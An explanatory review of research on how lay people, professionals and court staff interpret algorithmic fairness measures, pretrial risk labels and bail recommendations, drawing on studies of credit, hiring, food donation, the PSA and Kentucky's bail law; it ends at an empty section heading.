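For *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people with no training in AI. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher examining a model that sorted loan applicants into good and bad credit. Participants chose which of the model's 20 inputs to check for unfairness, picked a fairness measure for each, and set the most unfairness they would accept. The researchers analysed the answers of 26 participants.

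Experts working with the same data often check only age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. These participants checked six inputs on average, and together they covered every input except the amount of the loan. Fifteen of them, most of the group, wanted to check whether having a telephone number affected the result, although discrimination law would rarely help someone refused a loan for lacking one. One participant called the use of telephone numbers "nonsense".

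No participant chose statistical parity, one of the measures experts use most. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular choice, with 31 of the 128 pairings of an input with a measure. In the version participants saw, this test changes one fact about an applicant, such as age, and checks whether the model's answer changes. One participant explained that "it's a question of treating people the same". But a lender can pass the test by removing age from the model, and the model might still penalise young applicants for their short employment histories. Participants who chose the test to protect young people could therefore get less protection than they expected.

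Participants also set strict limits on unfairness, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equal error rates between foreign workers and others. Luo and colleagues contrast such limits with a legal benchmark of 20% and a common development standard of 10%. The comparison is rough, because the legal benchmark is for statistical parity, which no participant chose. Participants may also have been strict because the researchers did not ask them to weigh fairness against drawbacks such as less accurate predictions or fewer loans.

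Luo and colleagues excluded the other four participants because these participants cared about which inputs the model should use, not about its results. They thought a fair model should accurately judge whether people could repay. Excluding them made sense in a study of how people assess outcomes, but their view is also an answer to what "fair" means. Of the remaining 26 participants, 16 partly shared this view, objecting to inputs such as age as irrelevant to repaying a loan.

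### Rejecting a measure or misunderstanding it

In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) interviewed 17 professionals in the Netherlands with experience of hiring and diversity, including recruiters, personnel managers and diversity officers. They explained five fairness measures in plain language and pictures. Participants rated how well they understood each measure, how fair it was and whether it would improve gender balance. The examples never mentioned algorithms, so that opinions about machines would not affect the ratings.

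To illustrate statistical parity, Sarkar and Liem used a job with 70 male and 30 female applicants, where 30% of each group went through: 21 men and nine women. The participants understood this well, and most argued that it was unfair, but for conflicting reasons. A recruitment technology consultant did not want to consider gender at all: "I want to select the best candidates." A participant who worked in personnel thought the rule did too little and wanted the minority group to make up at least half of the pool. Explaining the measure again would not resolve their disagreement, and changing it to satisfy one would make it worse for the other.

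Participants also disliked equal opportunity, which requires a tool to accept the same share of suitable men as of suitable women. Someone first has to decide who is suitable, and in the example an earlier selection committee had done so. If that committee had approved 20 men and five women, a tool that accepted 16 of the men and four of the women would pass. Many participants pointed out that such a tool would copy any bias the committee had. They understood the measure well enough to find the kind of problem researchers look for when testing construct validity.

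Their reaction to calibration was harder to interpret. In this example, calibration meant that men and women with the same score were equally likely to have won the earlier committee's approval. Eleven of the 17 found this confusing or illogical, and some wanted to know what the points were based on. Most rated its fairness at three or lower out of five, but a three meant "don't know". Participants who did not understand the rule were not rejecting it, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether professionals would accept calibration.

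Participants preferred counterfactual fairness and the rule that similar people should get similar results, the two measures that concern individuals. Most rated both as fair, but many doubted that they could use them. One participant said of the similarity rule, "It's the most fair thing to do, but it doesn't make any sense." Another imagined a man and a woman who had finished their doctorates in the same year and published 16 papers each. If the woman had taken maternity leave twice, she had been more productive in the time she had, so it was unclear whether the two were alike. This participant understood the rule and had run into the familiar difficulty of deciding who counts as similar.

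These participants worked on fair hiring professionally. Lay people may find the measures harder, and their preferences are less consistent from study to study. Sarkar and Liem cite an earlier experiment in which lay people judged predictions about reoffending and skin cancer. The participants struggled with the more complex measures and preferred statistical parity, the simplest, which nobody chose in the credit study. The two studies differed in subject, the options they offered and how much help people got, so neither shows which measure the public wants.

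The credit study also shows that a value can be hard to tell from a misunderstanding. One participant wanted foreign workers to have "the same chance" of a good rating as the native population, whether their credit was good or bad, and chose a measure of equal error rates. The participant's words could equally describe statistical parity, which ignores whether people can repay. Another participant expected a model that passed the counterfactual test to also treat similar applicants alike. It might not, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff even if changing their gender would not change either decision.

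Nine participants said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand, even with explanations on screen and a researcher in the room, neither of which is available to a person who gets a rejection letter from a bank. Both studies also relied largely on what people said about their own understanding, but people can feel sure of a definition and still apply it wrongly. Asking participants to work out whether a given set of decisions satisfied each measure would separate confusion from disagreement more reliably.

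### A fair share of donated food

People can also understand every option and still disagree. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and other organisations. A manager chose where each donation went. She had 238 recipients to keep in mind, and admitted she might favour places that answered the phone, or one where "a kid smiled at me" on her last visit. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, so someone had to write down what a fair choice was.

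In 2017, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, described interviews with the people involved. They showed participants three possible rules. The efficient rule sent food to the nearest organisation, the equal rule picked one at random, and the need-based rule also used a draw but gave needier organisations a better chance. The paper gives the number of interviewees as 31, but lists only these 26:

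| Group | People listed | What they thought fairest |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1 | A mix of distance and need |
| Donors | 4 | Distance or need; nobody preferred the equal rule |
| Volunteers | 5 | Three chose the equal rule, one need and one distance |
| Staff of recipient organisations | 5 | Mostly need at first, but three would not rank needs |
| Food pantry clients | 5 | Need |
| Members of the public | 6 | Need |

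Some of the differences reflect the work each person did. Two volunteers knew that the efficient rule favoured short trips. One, who made weekly deliveries, liked it partly because longer trips took more of volunteers' own time and fuel. The other, who regularly drove to neighbourhoods far from the centre, asked, "But how is that fair?", because the rule would again push out a Black community that did not live near the donors.

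Self-interest doesn't fully explain what people consider fair. Two recipient organisations that already got frequent donations from large grocery chains nearby said they would accept a rule that reduced their advantage.

An abstract preference can weaken when people have to apply it. Most staff at the recipient organisations first thought that food should go where the need was greatest. But when interviewers asked them to rank the factors that would measure need, three of the five declined. One did not know whether it was more important to feed people who had been hungry "for 10 years or 10 weeks". A survey that asked only the first question would have found agreement on a need-based rule that these three were unwilling to apply.

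Each group had only a few people, too few to show what most donors or volunteers believe. But they were discussing a service they used or worked for, and a system that someone was going to build, so their answers are better evidence than ratings of an imaginary program, at least about this charity.

### Who settles the meaning at work

Few organisations interview everyone affected before they build a system, so the people working on it usually decide what fairness means for it. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 software practitioners across 23 countries. The interviewees tended to confuse fairness with accuracy at first, then described it in several ways, including data quality, model behaviour, the handling of sensitive attributes such as race, and ethical responsibility.

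How developers define fairness affects what they do. A developer who thinks of fairness as good data might collect more records from a group with too few and consider the job done. One who thinks of it as model behaviour would still compare the model's errors across groups, and might find a large gap despite the new records. Both could honestly tell a client they had dealt with fairness.

Written requirements do not always clarify what fairness means. Boufaied and colleagues describe a loan system required to treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider applicants' finances to judge whether they can repay, so a developer could not tell what would violate this rule. Even researchers can use the terms inconsistently. The same paper's introduction treats demographic parity and statistical parity as one measure, but a later passage treats them as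 two measures that a system is unlikely to satisfy together.

The practitioners also often give fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. Some of the resulting unfairness therefore has nothing to do with how anyone defines fairness. A team can agree on a definition and still release a system without testing it, because the client's deadline is too close.

For *Making Fairness Work*, Knippschild, Riemer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 HR professionals, software developers and consultants about HR software. They found that people's organisations, roles and dealings with each other also shaped what they took algorithmic fairness to mean. An employer may therefore buy a tool that reflects its consultant's or developer's idea of fairness without knowing that its own staff have a different one.

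In public bodies, developers often decide what fairness means because nobody else does. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, interviewed 11 people working on algorithms in the Dutch public sector. They found that policymakers, civil servants and subject experts were less involved than developers. Policymakers and the officials who used the systems often lacked the technical skill to interpret the output, and relied on developers to make decisions about fairness. Developers ended up advising on policy too, sometimes without the skills to do so.

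A developer building a fraud model may have to choose which facts about a claimant count as signs of fraud. This choice is partly technical, but it also determines which claimants officials will investigate. Developers did not necessarily seek this power. One participant found it "hard to get a focused answer" about how social workers would use a model.

Dankloff and colleagues report that citizens were "structurally absent" throughout. An earlier version of the study, *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, describes the 11 participants as developers, managers and advisers, ten of whom had worked on social security. No benefit claimants took part, so the study has the same gap it found. The participants were well placed to know who makes the decisions, but there were only 11 of them, all from one country.

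### When the wording or the stakes change the answer

When researchers do ask the public about a system, the name they give it can affect the answers. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, which reports two online experiments, mostly with people in the UK. In the first, 397 participants each saw one of ten terms. They considered "artificial intelligence" more complex than a "computer" and more human-like than most of the alternatives. But the term made no significant difference to how well they thought the system would do 13 tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting reoffending, compared with a human.

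In the second experiment, 622 people read about an employee called Chris. In one story, a decision-maker told him which machine part to check. In the other, the decision-maker judged his performance from recordings of his customer calls. Within each story, the researchers changed only the decision-maker's name, which was either "a manager" or one of six terms for a system.

Overall, participants thought the decision was fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". "Computer program" had no clear advantage over "artificial intelligence". The effect also depended on the task, so a company could not make every system seem fairer by choosing one name. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best fairness ratings of the six terms when the system judged Chris's calls and the worst when it assigned him work.

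The wording also had a limited effect on how fair participants thought the system was. Whatever the system was called, they thought it less fair than a manager for judging performance and about as fair for assigning work. The term also made no difference to their answers to a set of seven questions about procedure, such as whether the procedure was free of bias. Langer and colleagues suggest that small effects may cancel out over several questions, which is a good reason not to rely on a single question.

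Trust depended more on what the system was called. When the task was assigning work, participants trusted a "robot" or a "computer program" about as much as a manager, but trusted an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" significantly less. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people trust the same system because they used different words for it. The experiments took place before ChatGPT was released, so "artificial intelligence" may bring different things to mind today.

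A change in the stakes gives people a reason to answer differently. In the German survey, respondents brought up personal contact more often when the program was punishing someone than when it was helping. They may have applied one consistent principle, that people deserve a hearing when they have a lot to lose. A synonym gives no such reason for rating Chris's treatment differently.

People also tend to consider a system fairer when it decides in their favour. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by not telling participants how the model would rate them. This made the answers more impartial but less like those of real applicants, who usually learn the result before they judge its fairness.

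Much of the research has a similar limitation. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, almost all from Western democracies and 23 from the US alone. Many studies also ask people to judge invented cases. Szafran and Bach describe an exception, in which Van Nuenen and colleagues surveyed 663 people from disadvantaged or marginalised groups about unfair treatment they had experienced from computer systems. Respondents reported losing access to jobs and other resources, and being forced into categories that did not fit them. They also often complained that they could not see how the systems worked, a concern that made up only 0.6% of the reasons Germans gave when judging imaginary systems.

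## How the word "risk" is read

Experiments suggest that judges and probation officers interpret "high risk" very differently from one another, even though they read risk scores as part of their work. One reason is that a risk label leaves out much of the information behind it.

Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to use when deciding whether to release people before trial. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crimes, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Its reports also recommend an action, which can have an effect separate from that of the scores. In Utah, judges made their first decision from paper files without a hearing. Apart from the PSA, they had only the charges, an officer's short account of the arrest and the results of any criminal record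 search they chose to run.

### From a criminal record to a label

Developers first have to choose an outcome to predict. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. The trial counted a defendant as failing to appear if the court issued a warrant after a missed court date. People often call this "flight", but a defendant who mixed up the dates counts the same as one who left the country. The Appeal's investigation into the PSA in Chicago, *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, cites studies in which text message reminders cut missed court dates by as much as 25%. A reminder is unlikely to stop someone from fleeing, so many people who miss court have probably forgotten the date.

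The trial counted a new crime if police arrested or cited someone for an offence that can carry a jail sentence. As with COMPAS, police records were used as a measure of crime. The flag also depends on what counts as "violent". Chicago's mayor complained that the PSA did not count gun possession as a violent crime, so a judge who assumed that it did would misread the flag.

Some tools merge several outcomes into one number. For an experiment in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) built a tool that estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. A score of 40% could describe someone who often forgets appointments or someone who often steals cars. A reminder of the court date might be enough for the first person but not for the second.

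Developers then estimate a probability from what happened to other people, and the estimate may not hold elsewhere. In the data behind the PSA, 55% of people who scored a six, the highest score for new crimes, were rearrested before trial. Judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, saw the same score, but only 24% of released defendants who had it faced new charges between October 2017 and December 2018.

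The probability also describes only what would happen without an intervention. Imai and colleagues point out that cash bail might prevent one defendant from offending, make no difference to another and make a third more likely to offend. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released without bail, and bail would reduce the first one's chance to 10% but leave the second one's unchanged. Both would get the same risk score. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "needs bail" is assuming that bail would reduce the risk, an effect nobody has estimated. Imai and colleagues propose a framework for scores that compare the outcomes of different decisions, but they have not built such a score for courts to use.

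Cutting the probabilities into categories removes more detail. If "moderate" covers 20% to 50%, people at either end get the same label although one is more than twice as likely to reoffend. The label also depends on the number of categories. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Gordon*, in which a tool with three categories rated a man "high-risk" for another sexual offence and a tool with five rated him "average risk". A judge who saw only one of the reports would not have known from it that the tools disagreed.

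Finally, the names and numbers given to risk categories can be misread. A California regulation quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) sorts people on parole into five categories based on their likelihood of a felony arrest within three years. It defines "High Risk Violence" as a "greater risk of reoffending with a violent offense", but not how great the risk is or whose risk it exceeds. Categories three, four and five all mean "high risk", for drug, property and violent offences respectively, although the numbering from one to five looks like a scale from safe to dangerous.

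### When violence is rare

The gap between a label and its meaning is widest for rare outcomes. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the share of US defendants arrested for a violent felony before trial at 2% to 5% in most places. How often a violence flag is right, its PPV, depends on this base rate and on the tool's likelihood ratio (its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate). If *p* is the base rate and LR the likelihood ratio, then:

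**PPV = 1 / (1 + [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [1/LR])**

With a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 4, this gives 1/(1 + 32.3/4), or about 11%.

The same result is easier to see with 10,000 defendants. Police will arrest 300 of them for violence if they are released. Suppose the tool flags 40% of those 300, which is 120 people, and 10% of the other 9,700, which is 970. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. Yet only 120 of the 1,090 flagged people will be arrested for violence, because 10% of the larger group is far more people than 40% of the smaller one.

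The table keeps the likelihood ratio at 4 and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right | Flagged people for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 17% | 6 |
| 3% | 11% | 9 |
| 2% | 8% | 13 |
| 1% | 4% | 25 |

A base rate of 20% is realistic for arrests of any kind, so a tool can predict those tolerably well and still predict violence poorly. At a base rate of 3%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be right. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach between 2 and 6. Rescaling the scores to match local arrest rates would make the percentages more accurate, but it would not change how people are ranked, so the tool would be no better at separating the dangerous from the harmless. Raising the cutoff far enough might make most flags right, but the tool would then miss most of the people it was meant to find.

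These base rates may be too low because they come from people whom courts released, and those they detained may have been more dangerous. Pollanen accepts this, but even at a base rate of 6%, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 for half its flags to be correct.

Unequal policing can make the same label less reliable for one group than for another. In an invented example, Pollanen gives two groups the same rate of violence but assumes that peaceful people in the second group have more marks on their records because police watch them more closely. The label is correct for 64% of the people who receive it in the first group and 11% in the second. Because the model is deliberately simple, the example illustrates how the problem could arise but doesn't measure how large it is.

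The figures from Cook County were even lower than 11%. The Appeal found that 1% of released defendants with a violence flag were charged with a new violent crime, compared with 0.5% of those without the flag. "Twice as likely" and "99% were not charged" both describe flagged defendants accurately, but could give a reader opposite impressions. The data leave out people who stayed in jail, including most "high risk" defendants, so the flag may have looked less useful than it was. But the way others described the flag could also lead judges to read too much into it. In Kentucky, 3% of flagged defendants were arrested for a new violent offence, against 1% of defendants overall, while the courts stated in their training materials that flagged people were 17 times more likely to commit violence. A spokesperson called the figure a mistake after The Appeal asked about it.

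A flag that is usually wrong can still be informative. Among the 10,000 invented defendants, 11% of those with a flag would be arrested for violence, compared with 2% of those without one. "High risk" can suggest, correctly, that flagged defendants are more likely than others to be violent, or, incorrectly, that they will probably be violent.

Whether 11% is high also depends on what is at stake. Most people would refuse to board a plane with an 11% chance of crashing but would not cancel a picnic over an 11% chance of rain. Pollanen compares the figure with the legal standard of "more likely than not", while stressing that this is an analogy. Even with excellent evidence that someone has an 11% chance of committing violence, a court would still have to decide whether 11% is enough to jail them. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, whom The Appeal interviewed, notes that the US Supreme Court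 has given no clear guidance on this. She would apply the same threshold to defendants as to everyone else, so if a 3% risk would not justify locking up someone who has not been accused of a crime, it would not justify detaining a defendant.

Pollanen proposes printing a notice on risk reports that the flag "does NOT mean the defendant will be violent", that it is right about one time in nine, and that a court would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. This would give judges the probability that the label omits. But that probability depends on the local base rate, so a standard notice could itself mislead. In Cook County, a figure of 11% would have overstated the observed rate roughly tenfold. The notice would also help only if judges took numbers into account, and the experiments on how court staff read them give some reason to doubt that.

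### What court staff take a label to mean

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) studied how 309 people who worked in US juvenile justice, about four-fifths of them probation officers, interpreted risk labels. Everyone read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The descriptions differed only in whether Michael was Black or White and whether his risk was low, moderate, high or very high. Participants gave a numerical estimate of the chance that he would commit another crime in the following year. They later made similar estimates for young people in general.

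| Label | Michael: any crime | Young people in general: any crime | Young people in general: violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 53% or 55% (the paper gives both) | 73% | 57% |

The average estimates rise with each label, so the words convey an order but not a number. For Michael, estimates ranged from 0% to 50% when his risk was "low" and from 0% to 90% when it was "high". One person's "low" could therefore mean a higher probability than another's "high". McPhee and colleagues had no actual reoffending rates for each category, so they could not say who was right, but estimates this far apart cannot all be right.

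Participants' estimates for violence are also much higher than the 11% in Pollanen's example. The comparison is rough because participants were judging teenagers labelled for general reoffending, while the example concerns adults flagged for violence. Still, if judges in adult courts read a violence flag as a 43% or 57% chance, their estimates would be about four or five times too high.

Some staff were mistaken about what their tools reported. Thirty-three participants said their local tool gave the percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states where the tools had no such data.

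The label had no direct effect on what participants said they would do with Michael. After he tested positive for marijuana while on probation, they estimated how likely they were to have him placed outside his home. But each ten-point increase in their own estimates of his risk added about two percentage points to the likelihood of placement. The case was a weak test, because participants put the chance of revoking his probation at only about 10%, and a more serious violation might have drawn more varied answers. McPhee and colleagues also excluded 221 people who failed attention checks, including 123 who failed the question about Michael's risk level. The remaining participants had at least noticed the label, which a busy judge might not.

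Replacing the word "high" with a percentage may shift the disagreement to what the percentage means. Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave invented cases to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers across the US. Some saw a single probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, and others saw a range from 30% to 50%. Using a range to show that the estimate was uncertain made no difference to their decisions. Participants interpreted the number subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk.

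Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, tested a different change in wording. They showed 246 people working in pretrial courts a defendant's chance of either success or failure, expressed as a probability or a frequency. "A 70% chance of success" and "30 out of 100 people like this fail" give the same information, but the second might sound more alarming. Neither the framing nor the format changed recommendations overall.

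The defendant's race affected how participants used the risk level. Participants were more likely to attach conditions to a White defendant's release if the risk was high than if it was low, but the risk level made no such difference for Black defendants. A more accurate score for Black defendants would be of little use to readers who responded this way.

These null results count against the idea that a court can fix misreading just by choosing a better format. Presentation may still matter, because both studies used written cases rather than real jail decisions, and small effects are hard to detect with a few hundred people. Pollanen's notice goes further than either change because it also explains what the number means. Researchers could test it in the same way before a court relied on it.

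### How a score changes the weight of risk

A risk score may change how dangerous a judge thinks a defendant is. Even if the judge understands the score perfectly, it may also lead the judge to give danger more weight relative to the defendant's liberty or the effect of jail on a family. Legislators who adopt a score usually intend only the first effect.

Green and Chen designed an experiment to tell these effects apart. They recruited 2,140 people online without selecting for legal or financial expertise. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applicants for government home improvement loans. To learn whether participants gave risk more weight in their decisions, Green and Chen needed to know how risky participants thought each defendant or applicant was. But asking them before they decided would have made them think about risk, so one set of participants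 estimated the risks and another made the decisions. Within each set, only some participants saw the tool's estimate.

The tool made participants' predictions more accurate in both settings. It also changed their decisions in ways the new predictions could not explain. A ten-percentage-point rise in a defendant's perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the tool and by 2.39 with it. The tool made detention about six percentage points less likely at a perceived risk of 30%, and about nine points more likely at 60%.

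In Green and Chen's simulations, giving more weight to risk slightly lowered the overall detention rate. The rate fell more for white defendants than for Black defendants, so the gap between them widened from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

For loans, the tool reduced participants' average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led them to approve many more applications. But they rejected about the same share, roughly 22% without the tool and 23% with it. The simulations suggest that rejections would have fallen to about 15% if only the predictions had changed. Participants had also become more cautious at almost every level of risk, which offset the effect of the lower risk estimates.

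People who saw the tool's estimates gave more weight to risk but did not seem to notice. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than people who did not see the estimates.

The tool showed only percentages, without labels or advice, so a word like "high" cannot have caused the shift. Green and Chen suspect that a risk score draws attention to whatever it measures. If so, giving judges an equally prominent estimate of the harm a defendant would suffer in jail might shift their decisions the other way. The experiment did not test this, and it could not explain why the effects differed between loans and detention.

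The main limitation is that judges may not behave like people recruited online. They have legal training and answer for their decisions, and they may already weigh risk heavily. But some evidence suggests that a score can change their decisions too. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced an invented defendant. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a richer one. The experiment could not show whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or the importance they gave it.

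### When judges use the score

Judges can also use risk scores selectively. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts and found that most cited a score when it helped them and otherwise set it aside.

How judges used risk scores depended partly on how much time they had. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said he would look into why a defendant had a high score. But he found scores most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file, which is when he was least able to check them. Judge Williams found very high and very low scores helpful, but not those in the middle.

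Other judges had a different idea of risk from the one built into the score. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long, old criminal record. In another case, she detained a man who had a low score but had used a gun with a high-capacity magazine. The tool did not count weapons. Garcia understood both scores but thought the tool had left out facts that mattered.

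Scores can also protect judges from criticism. Several judges feared news coverage if someone they released hurt a person, whereas nobody would report that they had jailed someone harmless. Judge Hall admitted using a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. In hearings that Esthappan watched, judges opened by saying that a validated tool guided their decisions, then used the phrase "despite the" score when they departed from it.

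Esthappan concludes that scores help judges legitimise harsh decisions. The interviews more strongly support the broader claim that judges use scores selectively. Garcia rejected a high score because it was too harsh, and Hall's example concerned a victim who wanted someone locked up. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure how scores affected outcomes, so it cannot show whether harsh uses were more common than lenient ones.

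Selective use weakens one of the main arguments for risk tools, that they make judges more consistent. Two judges may form quite different views of the same defendant from the same file, but a tool at least gives them the same rating to start from. Greene and colleagues describe the hope that defendants with similar characteristics will get similar sentences. The argument has some support. McPhee's participants broadly agreed on the order of the labels, and in a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the scores.

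Judges who agree on the order of the labels can still be inconsistent if one reads "high" as 20% and another as 80%, or if they disregard it in different cases. But if every judge read an 11% flag as near-certain violence, the court would be consistent and would detain far too many people. Greene and colleagues add that some disagreement is useful, because an experienced judge may notice a relevant detail that others missed. Garcia's concern about the magazine may be an example. A written score makes inconsistency easier to see, because a court can record when judges depart from the score and ask them why.

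### High-risk people and high-risk systems

"High-risk" has another meaning in European law. A court that calls a defendant high-risk means that the defendant may endanger others or miss a hearing. Under the EU's AI Act, the term describes a system that may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including those of a defendant it assesses.

The Act classifies systems largely by their purpose, and its list of high-risk systems includes tools that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. A bank's credit tool can therefore be a high-risk system even if it rates every applicant as low risk. A person labelled high risk can lose their freedom or be refused a loan, whereas classifying a system as high-risk requires the companies that build and use it to take precautions, such as testing it and arranging for human oversight. An applicant who learns that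 a "high-risk system" assessed them could easily think that the bank considers them a danger, although the classification is meant to protect them.

The Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, but a pretrial score for new crimes reflects only likelihood. A defendant who will probably shoplift again can therefore score higher than one with a small chance of killing someone.

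## How decision-makers read a recommendation

A prediction estimates what will happen, such as "this defendant has a 20% chance of missing court." To turn it into a recommendation about what to do, such as "release her without bail," somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that people usually lump predictions and recommendations together as "the algorithm," although the same predictions can support many different recommendations.

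In 2011, courts in Kentucky used a 12-question checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. That June, a new state law recommended that judges not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Money bail is a sum that defendants must post to get out of jail before trial. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching what judges already did would have covered only scores below 4. The scores did not determine the cutoff, and legislators chose a much more lenient one because they wanted to reduce the jail population.

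A judge who hears "no money bail recommended" can read it in several ways.

| Reading | What the judge takes it to mean | What might lead the judge to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | This defendant is probably safe to release | Knowing something the tool leaves out |
| Default | Do this unless there is a reason not to | A reason that seems worth giving |
| Instruction | The legislature expects this | Little short of an obvious mistake |
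| Cover | If this goes wrong, I can point to the recommendation | A case so alarming that the excuse would fail |

A judge may have more than one of these in mind. Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer, so it was formally a default. Some may still have felt that the legislature was telling them what to do.

### Kentucky's natural experiment

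Many places introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which one changed decisions. In Kentucky, judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before the recommendations began, and the formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013. An officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and described the person and the alleged offence, and the judge decided within a few minutes. Judges heard only the risk level, not the number of points.

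Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from this period. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so she excluded those offences. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%. Decisions about high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, hardly changed.

Albright then compared defendants on either side of the cutoff, who had nearly the same predicted risk, before and after the law took effect. The two groups also had different risk labels, and those with 14 points were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so she could subtract their effect.

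| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 13 | "Moderate", no recommendation | "Moderate", no money bail recommended |
| Score of 14 | "High", no recommendation | "High", no recommendation |
| Estimated gap in release without money bail | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges released only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 without requiring money bail, so the increase is about 40% relative to that rate.

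Part of it could be because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have been reacting to labels they had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used the labels, Albright looked at the boundary between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

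The 6.5-point gap at the higher cutoff before the law therefore arose when judges used the labels only 80% of the time. If they had always used them, the labels could have produced a gap of at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). The law made judges use the labels in the remaining 20% of cases, which could explain up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation itself would then account for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

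The estimate for defendants near the cutoff was 40% in Albright's November 2024 version and is 50% in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In Albright's April 2025 version, 50% is the uncorrected estimate for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The 30% to 40% range is better to cite, although it relies on less than three months of data from before the law and assumes that judges used labels equally often at both boundaries.

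### Why the judges changed their decisions

Albright tested two theories. In the first, a recommendation matters only because it helps judges predict what a defendant will do. Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk levels, and the recommendation followed automatically from them, so on this theory it should have changed nothing. In the second, a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. Albright's model has judges set money bail when:

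**chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detention**

Suppose a defendant released without money bail has a 20% chance of misconduct, meaning missing court or getting arrested again, and the judge would suffer 10 units of blame for it. The expected blame for leniency is 2 units. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge considers that as bad as 3 units of blame, setting bail is equivalent to 1.5 units, so the judge sets it. Now suppose that a recommendation to be lenient reduces the blame for misconduct to 6 units. The expected blame for leniency falls to 1.2 units, and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the chance of misconduct is still 20%.

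Blame matters so much in this model because a mistaken release is visible while a mistaken detention is not. Several of the judges Esthappan interviewed worried about this imbalance. McKay notes that lenders face it too, since an applicant they reject never gets the chance to repay.

The results are strong evidence against the first theory. Albright also looked at defendants who were charged only with misdemeanors and had zero points, whom any judge would recognise as low risk. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%, although judges can have learned very little about them from the label.

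The case for the second theory is weaker, because judges would also have become more lenient if they read the recommendation as an order or took the easiest option. Since the labels came without probabilities, some judges might also have concluded from the law that "moderate" was less dangerous than they had thought, although this would not explain the change for defendants with zero points. Albright says only that the results are consistent with a change in the consequences of errors. She adds anecdotes about blame, including one about a school therapist who was reluctant to go against a high-risk rating: "you're just going to let them go?"

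### When departing from a recommendation is costly

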